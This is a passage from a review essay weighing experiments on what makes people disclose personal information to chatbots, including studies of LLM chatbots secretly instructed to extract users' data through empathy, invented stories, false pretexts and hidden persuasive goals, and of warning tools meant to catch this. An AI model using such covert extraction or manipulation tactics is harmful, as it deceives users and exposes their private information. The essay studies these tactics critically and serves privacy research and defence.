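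The more recent *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, by Park, Park and Seo, describes two chatbots that asked students the same questions about stress, except that one shared its own worries first. Students named the causes of their stress more concretely to the chatbot that shared. Stress levels assessed from its conversations were within one point of a standard questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the other chatbot. If this holds up, such sharing makes answers more informative as well as longer. However, students have good reason to be open with a chatbot meant to help them with stress, and what they disclosed was the subject of the conversation rather than something extra the chatbot was trying to learn.

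### What a more open partner adds

Language models readily write about feelings and memories when asked to play a person. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* to test how people respond to a partner who reveals more. In 2024, 492 students in Germany answered a series of questions online and, after each answer, read their partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got personal ones, such as one about their most treasured memory.

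Participants received prewritten answers instead of talking with a live partner. Six real students had written one set, and Google's PaLM 2 had written another while posing as six students. The researchers could therefore give people either set and say it came from a human or an AI.

The researchers used software to measure self-disclosure as the share of words in a text that were self-related pronouns ("I", "my"), emotion words or social words such as "friend" or "family". In the personal conversations, these words made up 38% of PaLM 2's answers and 32% of the human ones. When students believed they were talking to a human, such words made up 34.8% of their own answers if the text they received came from PaLM 2 and 33.3% if it came from a person (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The students' answers totalled a little under 200 words in both cases, so the difference amounts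 to two or three words over the whole conversation.

The measure is also a poor proxy for how much personal information people disclose. It gives "My friends make me happy" a very high score and a date of birth no score at all. The results show at most that people's style shifted slightly toward that of a more open partner, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' result.

The reciprocal chatbot in the 502-person trial told stories about other people. The closest test of that feature measured only how people felt. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, had people discuss their careers with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One shared nothing about itself, another made brief general remarks about having felt the same, and the third had an invented life story that included a problem like the user's. For example, a computer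 science student worried about finding work might talk to a chatbot presented as a young graduate who had struggled to break into AI research.

The 170 people in the analysis rated rapport lowest with the first chatbot and highest with the third. But people who got an invented life story had chosen it from five, and having a choice may have made them like the chatbot more. The researchers did not report whether people told it more about themselves, so the experiment supports the idea that relatable stories make a chatbot pleasant to talk to, but not that they draw out information.

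### Is it the empathy?

None of these experiments varied empathy alone. Liang and colleagues' most emotional chatbot both expressed empathy and talked about its own feelings, so either could have produced the longer replies.

*Can LLMs and humans be friends?* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about empathy, but all of it comes from what people said afterwards. In two studies, the first with 29 young adults in South Korea and the second with another 53, participants worked through 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o, in three rounds of up to 15 minutes each. In the first study, average closeness to the chatbot rose from 2.3 after the first round to 3.5 after the third, on a seven-point scale.

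The abstract reports that gradual self-disclosure increased intimacy "regardless of persona reciprocity". The researchers used "persona reciprocity" to mean how closely the chatbot's invented personality matched the user's. They didn't test whether it mattered if the chatbot shared anything in return. They also didn't include a group whose questions stayed at the same level, so people may have felt closer by the third round merely because they had been talking for longer.

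Several people in the first study thought the chatbot agreed with everything and sympathized mechanically. For the second study, the researchers instructed it to write more casually and to empathize only when a worry fitted its invented personality. Many people then found it warm and surprisingly natural. But about 19% of those whose chatbot had a similar or neutral personality found it too positive or empathetic, and one compared it to Joy, the relentlessly cheerful character in the film *Inside Out*.

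Someone who finds a chatbot's sympathy fake may well tell it less, so more empathy does not necessarily lead to more disclosure. But Hong and colleagues measured only closeness, which may not reliably indicate how much people reveal. In the personal conversations that Kleinert and colleagues studied, students who used more self-disclosing words did not feel significantly closer to their partner (the correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

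### Does it matter if people think they are talking to a human?

Everyone in the 502-person trial knew they were talking to a chatbot. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (2025), Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues tested whether an introduction can change how much people write. Each of 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Both asked about health, work, social life and personal goals.

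Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people wrote longer replies to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. Most of them suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the framing alone must therefore have made the difference. That is possible, but they weren't certain that Sam was a chatbot, and even a small chance that a human was reading might have led them to write fuller answers. They may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to treat Sam differently.

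People rated D12, the chatbot, slightly friendlier than Sam, the supposed human. They wrote more to Sam but expressed stronger emotions in their replies to D12, and it isn't obvious which of these counts as opening up. With only 22 people, the size of either difference is very uncertain.

Kleinert and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. In the personal conversations, 334 students read answers that came from PaLM 2 or from a person, under either label:

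| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the partner (1 to 9) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Total length of the student's answers | 198 words | 182 words |
| Share of self-disclosing words | 34.1% | 34.1% |

Kleinert and colleagues measured self-disclosure as a share of words and found that the label had no significant effect. But answers were about 8% shorter under the AI label, so the average number of self-disclosing words was also lower, at roughly 62 compared with 68. By either measure, students disclosed nearly as much to an apparent AI as to an apparent human.

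Hong and colleagues told about half of the people in their second study that they were talking to an AI and let the rest believe it was a person. Closeness did not differ significantly between the two groups. This doesn't contradict the German result, because with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference that small.

### A chatbot that promises to forget

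People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never see that person again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether a chatbot can produce the same effect. On two consecutive days, 127 people in the United States talked to a chatbot. It told half of them that it was a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation, and that this would help it remain free of judgement. It told the other half that it was a friendly companion who would remember and get to know them, and on the second day they could also see the previous day's conversation on the screen.

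On one day the chatbot asked about hobbies and tastes, and on the other about loneliness and broken relationships. Half the people got the emotional questions first. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a promise of confidentiality, although promising not to remember is not quite the same as promising not to tell anyone.

When the emotional questions came first, people were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger, rating their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the companion. When they had discussed their hobbies the day before, there was no significant difference in comfort, and they enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the companion. Several people said the easy topics had given them time to get to know the companion. One person who talked to the companion kept some answers about relationships vague, and another avoided names and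 other identifying details.

People's replies provide much weaker evidence. In answer to the emotional questions, they wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but individuals varied so much that this difference was not significant. The data are compatible with anything from about 3 fewer words for the stranger to 30 more. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers did not read the replies, so they could not count what people disclosed. People also rated themselves equally honest with both chatbots, at around 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for a difference to appear.

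Although the stranger promised to forget, the researchers stored every message in both groups to count words and fix technical problems. When a chatbot promises to forget, users still can't tell what the people who run it will keep.

### Easy questions first, and what other people answered

In the largest of these experiments, Themistocleous and colleagues randomly assigned 1,276 people in Britain to one of 27 versions of a web questionnaire. Every version had the same 18 questions, which ranged from shopping habits to drug use, sexual preferences and serious medical conditions. The questionnaire came from an invented company that collected personal data. People could skip any question, and the researchers measured the share they answered.

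The versions combined variations of three features. The questions went from least to most invasive, from most to least invasive, or in random order. Before each question, some people read that more than 90% of others had answered it, some read that fewer than 45% had, and some read nothing about other people. Some people also read a reason for asking before each question, some read an irrelevant fact about the company, and some read neither.

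| Feature | Highest share answered | Middle | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Easiest first: 93.9% | Random: 91.4% | Most invasive first: 89.8% |
| Other people | Most had answered: 94.0% | No information: 91.8% | Most had not: 89.4% |
| Statement | Reason for asking: 93.3% | None: 91.0% (see below) | Irrelevant fact: 90.9% |

The paper gives 91.95% for people who saw no statement, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 90.95%. The same 1,276 people average 91.7% when grouped by order or by what they read about others, so they must also average 91.7% when grouped by statement, which is possible only with the lower figure. The lower figure also fits the reported p-values. Using it raises the apparent effect of giving a reason from 1.3 percentage points to 2.3.

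With that change, asking easy questions first, saying that most people had answered, and giving reasons each raised the share of questions answered by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points over the neutral version, or less than half a question out of 18. The evidence is clearest for order (p = 0.033), followed by reasons (p = 0.05). The effect of saying that most people had answered fell slightly short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). Saying that most people had *not* answered significantly reduced disclosure, so beliefs about others do affect how much people disclose, though this experiment shows the discouraging effect more clearly than the encouraging one.

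The company would state an irrelevant fact before asking a question. For example, it would say that it operated in 17 countries before asking how often the person travelled. Moon's computer also offered a fact about itself before each question, but the company's facts produced no more answers than offering nothing. People may not feel they owe a company something for a fact they didn't want. Useful information might work better. Themistocleous and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to give a chatbot their email address after it had provided something useful.

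The effects of the features were also not additive. People who got all three helpful versions answered 96.3% of the questions. Those who read only that most people had answered, with no statement and a random order, answered 95.2%, which was not significantly lower.

The effects may look small partly because people answered about nine questions in ten even in the least favourable versions, which left little room for improvement. They perhaps answered so many because they had accepted a paid task that consisted of questions. The researchers also removed 139 people who did not finish or took too long. Some people would naturally quit a form that starts by asking about their sexual history, so the order of questions could matter more in a chat that people are free to leave.

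In this experiment, someone who replied "never" to a question about drugs counted as having disclosed, whether or not it was true. This might help explain why the results conflict with those of an earlier study. Themistocleous and colleagues report that Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2012) found people revealed more when the most intrusive questions came *first*, possibly because the later ones then seemed mild. That study examined whether people admitted to sensitive behaviour, not only whether they answered. Asking easy questions first may get more answers without getting more admissions, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

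Two strategies in the 84-person study, starting on an easy topic and drifting away from it and citing what other people do, rely on the same ideas, but the study was far too small to measure effects of this size.

### Human-like design and sensitive questions

A chatbot can also seem human without claiming to be, through its name, face or conversational style. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* reports that a human-like conversational style increased people's tendency to disclose information to a chatbot. However, a tendency measured by questionnaire may not match what people actually disclose.

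In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) ran an experiment with 222 people in which they varied how human-like a chatbot was and observed what people actually disclosed. A more human-like design could make the chatbot feel less socially distant, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human.

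Zhang and Zhu found that trust in a chatbot did not necessarily lead to disclosure, although earlier research had suggested that human-like chatbots make people more willing to disclose by increasing trust and reducing privacy concerns. Their finding is a serious problem for studies that measure trust and assume that disclosure follows. It also suggests caution in interpreting the 502-person trial, where people saw the reciprocal chatbot as less of a privacy risk but told it less than they told the direct one.

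People with greater privacy concerns disclosed less, but this link was weaker when the questions were highly sensitive. This is surprising because sensitive questions give people more to be concerned about. Perhaps even people with few general concerns hesitate over a very sensitive question, so their general attitude to privacy makes less difference. Or people may decide whether to answer such questions for other reasons, such as embarrassment or whether answering would help them. Either way, a feature that lowers concern might lead people to share many everyday facts but have little effect on whether they share the ones they guard most closely.

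### Measured behaviour and self-report

The table separates what people did from how they said they felt. A dash means that none of these experiments provides a usable result.

| Feature | What people did | What people reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot shares opinions or feelings | Replies two or three words longer (Liang and colleagues) | More rapport when the story fits the user (Oh and colleagues) |
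| Empathy alone | — | Warm to many, excessive to some (Hong and colleagues) |
| Partner introduced as human | Longer answers, same share of self-disclosing words (Kleinert and colleagues) | More closeness |
| Promise to forget | No significant difference in length (Cox and colleagues) | More comfort, but only if emotional questions come first |
| Easy questions first | 2.5 points more answered than in random order (Themistocleous and colleagues) | — |
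| Most others answered | 2.2 points more answered, not quite significant | — |
| Reason for asking | 2.3 points more answered, borderline | — |
| Human-like design | Trust did not necessarily lead to disclosure (Zhang and Zhu) | Less social distance, but possible unease |

The features best supported by people's behaviour were mostly tested on a form, while the evidence for the features most typical of a friendly chatbot is largely ratings. Even the behavioural effects are modest. What people read about others accounted for under 2% of the variation in how many questions they answered, whereas the hidden instructions accounted for about 44% of the variation in ranks in the 502-person trial. The two percentages describe different outcomes. Everyone who filled in the form also faced the same questions, and once everyone has been asked, how they are asked has much less room to affect what they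 disclose.

Researchers could test what each part of the reciprocal chatbot contributes by switching the parts on and off independently. Five features (empathy, validation, stories, reassurance and a promise of confidentiality) would give 2⁵ = 32 versions. With 20 people per version, the experiment would need 640 people, not many more than Zhan and colleagues recruited, and 320 people would see each feature while 320 would not. Every version would have to ask the same questions, or a difference in disclosure might again come from the questions. The researchers would also have to count true facts instead of words, since longer answers may not contain more true facts.

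## Did people notice what the chatbot was doing?

A person talking to a chatbot with hidden instructions might notice that it asks a lot of questions, and might see a risk in answering because they can't know who will read the conversation. They can notice both of these things without realizing that the chatbot has a purpose nobody has told them about. For example, the woman who wanted to retrain as a physiotherapist could find the questions about her money excessive and worry about a data breach, while still believing they were only meant to help with her budget.

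People in the 502-person trial noticed excessive questions and risk with some chatbots much more than with others. The 84-person study concludes that users failed to detect the manipulation, but its researchers report no question that would have tested this. The two studies measured different things:

| What a person might notice | Zhan and colleagues (502 people) | *Power of Words* (84 people) |
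| --- | --- | --- |
| Too many personal questions | Direct rating | No rating |
| Risk in answering | Direct rating | No rating |
| A hidden purpose | No rating | Inferred from other ratings and comments |

### Which chatbots seemed to ask too much

After the conversation, participants in the 502-person trial rated statements about their chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot agreed more strongly that it had asked for too much personal information than those who had used a benign or reciprocal one. They also considered the requests less relevant and less justified, and saw the chatbot as a greater privacy risk. Participants trusted the direct chatbot significantly less than both the benign and reciprocal ones, but trusted the user-benefit chatbot significantly less than only the benign one.

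Although the reciprocal chatbot was collecting personal information, its ratings for trust, relevance and justification did not differ significantly from the benign chatbot's. With about 125 people per strategy, the trial could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one. For perceived risk and the amount of information requested, Zhan and colleagues claim only that the reciprocal chatbot scored lowest of the three chatbots instructed to collect personal information, not that it matched the benign one.

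The three instructed chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, yet people rated two of them as asking for too much and were less bothered by the third. What counts as "too much" depends on how much seems necessary, so a single request for a name and age may feel more excessive than several questions about how a couple met, which may feel like conversation.

People could notice the questions and still give a low rating. One participant said that a reciprocal chatbot had asked for some personal information, but that they "didn't really mind" because the information wasn't too sensitive and the chatbot had been polite and kind.

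### What people objected to

Participants expressed discomfort with the questions in 33.6% of conversations with direct chatbots (roughly 40) and 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots (roughly 24). The true shares may well be higher, because these figures leave out people who felt uneasy but said nothing. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Direct chatbots sometimes asked where a person lived and then pressed for the specific city or area, and one participant refused to give either a city or a region.

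Many of the complaints were about questions that didn't fit the conversation. One participant wanted to change jobs and expected questions about their skills, but a user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age. They had to repeat their request to get the advice they wanted. Another participant was talking about their siblings, and had already shared names, addresses, occupations and childhood memories, when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact details, which the participant found odd and distracting.

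The second participant had already told the chatbot a lot that a stranger could misuse, so the request for contact details probably stood out because it was abrupt. Neither complaint shows that the person suspected a hidden purpose. Ordinary chatbots also lose track of the conversation and ask unhelpful questions, so people can easily mistake an intrusive question for a clumsy one.

Zhan and colleagues write that no participants reported any discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, but also that a very small number found some of its strategies unsettling, especially the relatable stories, which they called "inauthentic" and "unnecessary". One asked a reciprocal chatbot why it wanted the information, said the chatbot didn't need it, and added, "You're just an AI".

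"Very few" would have been more accurate than "no participants", because it is hard to be unsettled without feeling any discomfort. The researchers may have meant that nobody was uncomfortable with the personal questions themselves, but this last participant objected to exactly those. The objection also comes closer to challenging the chatbot's purpose than most of the published complaints about the direct chatbot, because the participant noticed the chatbot asking for information it had no apparent use for.

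### More questions without more perceived risk

The model behind the chatbot also affected one of the ratings. People who talked to a chatbot running on Llama 3 70B, the largest of the three models, were significantly more likely to think it had asked for too much personal information than people who talked to one running on Llama 3 8B (p = 0.01) or Mistral 7B (p = 0.0004). Ratings of risk and trust did not differ significantly between the models.

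The likely reason is that the largest model often asked several questions in quick succession. One participant mentioned looking for a new career and playing video games to keep busy. In a single reply, the chatbot asked what kind of games they liked, how seriously they took them, and whether they had considered freelance or part-time remote work. The participant replied, "Why do you ask so many questions?" and pointed out that most people ask one at a time. Another participant more gently suggested asking one question at a time.

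Both people noticed the number of questions, but they complained about it as a nuisance. This is the best evidence in the trial that people can find a chatbot too inquisitive without seeing it as more dangerous. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison pools the ratings for all four sets of instructions and might not show a difference if the larger model seemed riskier with only one of them.

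### Trust, effort and satisfaction in the 84-person study

Participants in *Power of Words* rated their chatbots on seven-point scales for usability, trust, satisfaction, negative opinions and several kinds of workload, such as effort and frustration. The researchers expected people who noticed the manipulation to find the conversation less pleasant and give lower ratings.

The adaptive chatbot chose its strategy according to the user's state. When the chatbots had no target, people found it more usable, trustworthy and satisfying than the stealth baseline, and said it took less effort to use. When the chatbots had a target, the adaptive one scored no worse than the baseline on usability, trust or satisfaction. It also took less effort and caused less frustration than the chatbot that used false pretexts and the one that picked its strategies at random.

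The researchers summarize these results in the abstract by writing that users "paradoxically rated the attacking chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy". For trust, that is true only of the untargeted conversations. They write that with targeted goals the approaches differed significantly on every dimension, but they report p-values of 0.15 for trust and 0.30 for satisfaction, which are well short of significance. The claim about empathy is based on participants' comments, because the researchers didn't use a scale to measure it.

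Even the statistically significant results are shaky. Each condition had about six people, and the researchers compared the ratings with the Friedman test, which is designed for studies in which the same people (or carefully matched ones) rate every option. Here each participant experienced only one approach, so the p-values may be too high or too low. The safest reading is that the strategies did not obviously spoil the experience.

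### Does a good rating mean that nobody noticed?

The ratings and comments don't establish that users failed to detect the manipulation, though the researchers infer this from them. A person who suspected that the chatbot was collecting information could still have found its advice useful, just as people can be happy with a supermarket loyalty card while knowing that it records what they buy. An overall trust score might fall if some users became suspicious, but it can't show how many did.

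The comparison group is another problem, because the stealth baseline also had a hidden goal. The ratings would have matched even if participants had been equally suspicious of both chatbots. Only a comparison with an ordinary chatbot could have shown whether the hidden goal reduced participants' trust in the adaptive chatbot.

The confusion between seeming intrusive and being found out began with the design of the chatbots. The researchers used "detectability" to mean a language model's estimate of how intrusive a planned reply would seem. A chatbot could score very well on this measure even if the user was certain it was trying to get information. The paper also defines a successful attack as one in which the user discloses the information and the strategy remains imperceptible. However, its success rates count only disclosure, so they would include a conversation in which the user noticed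 the strategy and answered anyway.

Participants' comments provide some evidence for each side. The researchers sorted them into six themes, none of which is about suspicion or feeling manipulated. This is the best argument for the researchers' conclusion, because if many people had worked out the chatbot's purpose, at least a few would probably have said so. But people often complained that the chatbots went off topic or gave irrelevant answers. The researchers counted 18 such comments about the targeted chatbot that chose strategies at random, and they acknowledge that such digressions could alert users. They also say the employee who refused to hand over a work password had recognized the risk.

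The study doesn't show how many of the 84 people suspected something. It's plausible that most didn't, but the researchers' measurements don't support the phrase "largely unnoticed", which they use elsewhere in the paper.

### How to find out what people suspected

Researchers can test whether people noticed by asking them before revealing what the chatbot was doing. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an experiment about advice. They had 488 people in the United States discuss a topic with a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful belief. For example, someone who asked about managing money might get a chatbot that nudged them toward risky decisions. After the conversation, before explaining anything, the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve.

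An open question like this is much better than asking people whether they noticed the chatbot collecting their data, which gives the answer away. But its position in the questionnaire matters. Smith and colleagues put it after questions about whether the chatbot had good intentions and whether its advice was biased, which could have suggested the idea to participants. In the 502-person trial, a question about the chatbot's purpose would have had to come before any ratings of privacy risk.

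Researchers would also need to ask the same question of people who had talked to a benign chatbot, because some people report noticing things that weren't there. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 150 of the 509 people in the control group (29.5%) said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI, although the researchers hadn't shown them one. Suppose 40% of people said a reciprocal chatbot had been gathering their information, and 30% said the same of a benign one. The hidden instructions would then account for only about ten percentage points of the suspicion.

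In the same experiment, some participants received a notice before the chat saying that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. At the end, 79.1% recalled the notice, and the rest either hadn't taken it in or had forgotten it. People who have to work out a chatbot's purpose from its questions alone would presumably do worse.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that people are good at spotting manipulation. The researchers showed eleven pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Each pair had one neutral reply and one manipulative one. In one pair, the manipulative reply raised intimate topics that the user hadn't brought up. Participants readily recognized blatant tactics, such as a chatbot posing as an authority, and also noticed intrusions on privacy.

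However, participants in this study could compare each reply with a neutral one, which people in a real conversation cannot do. They were also reading about someone else's problem and only had to judge the replies. Even so, they often missed or excused tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour, such as politeness and flattery, especially when they were thinking about the task in the scenario. The reciprocal chatbot's warmth also resembles ordinary chatbot behaviour. Shi and colleagues also found that some people recognized a manipulative reply and accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

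The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that people don't recognize a hidden purpose on their own. About half the participants saw notices during the conversation that pointed out manipulative passages and explained the hidden motive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the chatbot's intended direction than the beliefs of people who saw none, and they rated the same chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. If most people had already understood what the chatbot was doing, the notices should have changed little. But repeated warnings could also have lowered the ratings of people who were already suspicious, so the size of the change doesn't show how many people were unaware.

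When the same researchers interviewed 12 people about an early version of the system, one said they had felt the chatbot pushing them but did not know how it was doing so. A yes-or-no question about whether they noticed would have missed this partial awareness. The early chatbot was also so blatant that people often recognized its intentions unaided, and the researchers had to make it subtler. Detection rates evidently depend a great deal on how well a chatbot hides its purpose, so no single rate could apply to all such chatbots.

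### Why people who saw a risk still answered

In the 502-person trial, the two chatbots that people considered riskiest also collected the most personal information. Zhan and colleagues see this as a gap between what people knew and what they did, and connect it to the privacy paradox.

The ratings don't quite establish such a gap, because people gave them after the conversation. Someone might answer a dozen questions and decide only afterward that it was rather a lot. Disclosing a lot could itself make a chatbot seem risky. The researchers also compared groups rather than individuals. Open questions could draw facts out of relaxed people and alarm cautious ones, which would raise both the group's disclosure and its perceived risk even if the alarmed people told the chatbot very little. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who saw more risk disclosed less than others in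 the same group.

Some people clearly answered questions that bothered them, and they had understandable reasons. Most of what the chatbots collected was not very sensitive. A person can consistently think that a chatbot has no business asking their age and still answer because they see no harm in it. The participant who wanted to change jobs thought that giving a name and age might help with the problem at work, and was willing to share them.

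Usefulness was also the main reason in the 84-person study, where participants often thought the chatbot needed the information to do its job. One believed it asked for more details so that it could solve the task better. That explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete, but it was reasonable based on the conversation alone, since a good adviser would also ask for details.

Another participant found it hard to refuse the chatbot because it seemed so enthusiastic. This person may have wanted to refuse but felt that it would be rude, so an easy way to decline might help more than further information about the risk. Others gave false or vague answers under the same pressure, so a reply doesn't always mean that someone ignored the risk.

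### Warnings that appear before a message is sent

If people tend to overlook what they disclose while concentrating on a task, software could point it out at the right moment. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* and *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* both describe an experiment with such software involving the same ten computer science students, so they count as one piece of evidence.

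The students used an imitation of ChatGPT in two sessions, a few days apart, to summarize text, sort emails, search contracts and draft messages. The researchers had planted personal details in the documents and asked the students to treat these details as real or as their own, but didn't tell them the study was about privacy. In the second session, whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, street address, social security number or date of birth, a panel held the message back and listed the details it had found. The student could then remove the details, make them less precise, replace them with fake ones or send the message unchanged.

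Without the panel, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy, even though they were saying their thoughts aloud. With the panel, nine tried to send flagged details. Three of them disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four students began to delete details by hand before pressing send, but only after the panel had interrupted them.

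The effect seems to have lasted for at least a week. Before the study, only three students had mentioned disguising individual details as a way to protect themselves. In a survey a week or more after the last session, all ten mentioned it. Seven found the interruptions helpful, partly because the panel didn't block the rest of the screen.

The evidence is limited. There were only ten students, and all of them had the panel only in the second session, so practice alone might have made them more careful. But practice is unlikely to explain why they started disguising details immediately after getting that suggestion from the panel.

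The students' dependence on the panel is more worrying. The researchers deliberately left health and financial details off the panel's list, though a note on the panel said the list might be incomplete. They wanted to see whether people would protect these details unprompted. Five students noticed such details or realized that the panel might have missed something, but only one acted on it. People may therefore take the absence of a warning as a sign that a message is safe to send.

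### Would a warning catch a question that seems relevant?

The chatbot in that experiment had no hidden goal, and the personal details were already in the documents. These studies have not yet shown that a panel protects people from a chatbot that asks for information. There are good reasons to expect it to work for some questions but not others.

The panel would miss most of what people disclosed in the 502-person trial, because its list doesn't include common facts such as age, hobbies and country. For example, it would flag a date of birth but not "I'm 34." Better software could flag these facts too, but it would interrupt people constantly.

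How people respond to a warning is a more serious difficulty. Eight of the ten students decided which details to keep partly by asking whether the task required them. One was glad that removing details hadn't affected the chatbot's answer, because they didn't want to lose accuracy for the sake of privacy. This rule is reasonable with an honest chatbot, but a dishonest one influences what the task appears to require.

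A panel that flagged financial details would give people a moment to notice an irrelevant question, but it wouldn't help them see that a relevant one serves a second purpose. Suppose the woman who wants to be a physiotherapist had such a panel. It would interrupt her when she typed her salary, but she would correctly conclude that the chatbot needed the figure to plan a budget, and send it. If the chatbot then asked which bank she used, the same warning might well stop her from answering, because she would have time to realize that her bank has nothing to do with retraining.

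A false pretext is even harder to detect. In the 84-person study, one student gave a phone number to get study reminders. Even the existing panel would have shown a warning, but the reminders required a phone number, so removing it would have meant giving them up. To see a reason to remove it, the student would have needed to know that the reminder service didn't exist.

*Power of Words* suggests a different warning, which would appear when a chatbot repeatedly asks for sensitive information that is irrelevant to the task. It would catch the direct chatbot's clumsier questions, which people already tend to notice. It would help much less against the reciprocal chatbot, whose questions usually followed from what the person had just said. Zhan and colleagues foresee this problem, noting that a supportive conversation may look like an appropriate setting for disclosure.

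Warnings about individual details also don't cover what a model can infer from the rest of the conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) argues that privacy notices describe the data a company collects but not what someone could infer from it. A conversation about poor sleep or stress at work might reveal a person's psychiatric history, income or medication, even if they never typed anything a panel would flag. Two of the ten students thought that sharing only some details about a person was fairly safe, which is true only if the withheld details can't be inferred from the shared ones.

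A running list of everything users have disclosed might help them notice how much they have revealed, even when each question seemed relevant. But they may not read it. Smith and colleagues tried a permanent side panel that recorded every manipulative tactic in the conversation, and the people they interviewed rarely used it because they found it overwhelming. Labels on individual replies worked better.

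Those labels also revealed the hidden motive, which none of the other warnings can do. This was possible because the researchers controlled the chatbot. It wrote down its tactic and motive before each reply, and the labels came from this plan. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, which is all that an independent warning tool would have. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

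If researchers who know what to look for can't agree on which replies are manipulative, it is unfair to expect users to do better in the middle of a conversation. Companies that host other people's chatbots are better able to spot manipulation because they can inspect the instructions as well as the replies. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend that these companies audit the chatbots they host rather than leave users to protect themselves.

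## How far do the results apply outside these experiments?

Researchers paid the people in the two main studies to talk to a chatbot. The conversations lasted less than an hour and took place on a university's website, with models that are now more than two years old. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a career change differs in all these ways, and might disclose more or less than the participants did.

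When an experiment differs from ordinary use in a way that affects every group alike, the difference distorts the amounts people disclose more than the comparisons between chatbots. If trust in a university doubled what people told any chatbot, the counts would be too high, but the instructed chatbots would still collect more than the benign one, and the ratio would stay the same. A comparison would be distorted only if the experimental conditions favoured one chatbot over another. The finding that hidden instructions raise disclosure is therefore much more likely to hold elsewhere than any single figure, such as the 43.7% success rate for authenticating data in the 84-person study.

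### Paid participants and technical students

Everyone in the 502-person trial had completed at least 500 paid tasks, so they were used to answering researchers' questions, and they depended on researchers to approve their work. This probably made them readier than most people to answer a chatbot. But people from the same website don't answer everything automatically, since 38 of 50 skipped the optional form.

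The trial left out people who had never used a chatbot. Zhan and colleagues report that 95.5% of participants had used ChatGPT, and that their privacy concerns averaged 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the middle. We can't tell from the trial how newcomers would behave. They might disclose more because they don't know what happens to their messages, or less because the technology is strange to them.

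The 84-person study had mostly young, technical participants. *Power of Words* argues that its results therefore understate how much the general public would disclose, because students know more about technology and care more about privacy. That is plausible, but technical knowledge doesn't always make people say less. Flemings and Annavaram summarize a survey in which chatbot users who ran a language model on their own computer reported sharing most kinds of information more often than other users. Those users presumably felt safe because their messages stayed on the computer. Students who knew that a university was running the chatbot might also have felt safe, so it isn't clear that the public would disclose more than the students did.

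People disclosed personal information to instructed chatbots in English in one study and in Chinese in the other, which is some evidence that the basic result doesn't depend on language. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the size of the effect depends on the language. *Power of Words* suggests that norms of politeness could matter, and one of its participants found an enthusiastic chatbot hard to refuse.

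### Lonely, older and younger users

Lonely people might disclose more to a friendly chatbot than the average participant did. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Yutong Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Users with fewer close social ties reported disclosing more to chatbots.

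People with one standard deviation more close ties (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ) disclosed only 0.10 standard deviations less. All the personal characteristics in the researchers' model together explained about 3% of the differences in disclosure. If this holds for other chatbots, a sample with too few lonely people would understate average disclosure only slightly.

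Hidden instructions also won't necessarily work better on lonely people. If they already tell an ordinary chatbot about their health and family, an instructed one has less left to draw out. But they may find it harder to refuse a chatbot they have grown fond of. Researchers would need to randomly assign lonely people to instructed and ordinary chatbots to find out which effect matters more.

Older Character.AI users reported disclosing slightly more than younger ones. The 502-person trial included people up to age 75, but Zhan and colleagues compared chatbots, not age groups. Nobody under 18 took part in any of these studies, so we can't tell from them whether teenagers would disclose more or less than adults.

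### Trust in a university

Participants in the 502-person trial knew that researchers were running the chatbot, and people may well tell a university things they wouldn't tell an unknown company. If so, participants disclosed more in the trial than they would have to such a company's chatbot. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give three reasons why they think it doesn't invalidate their results.

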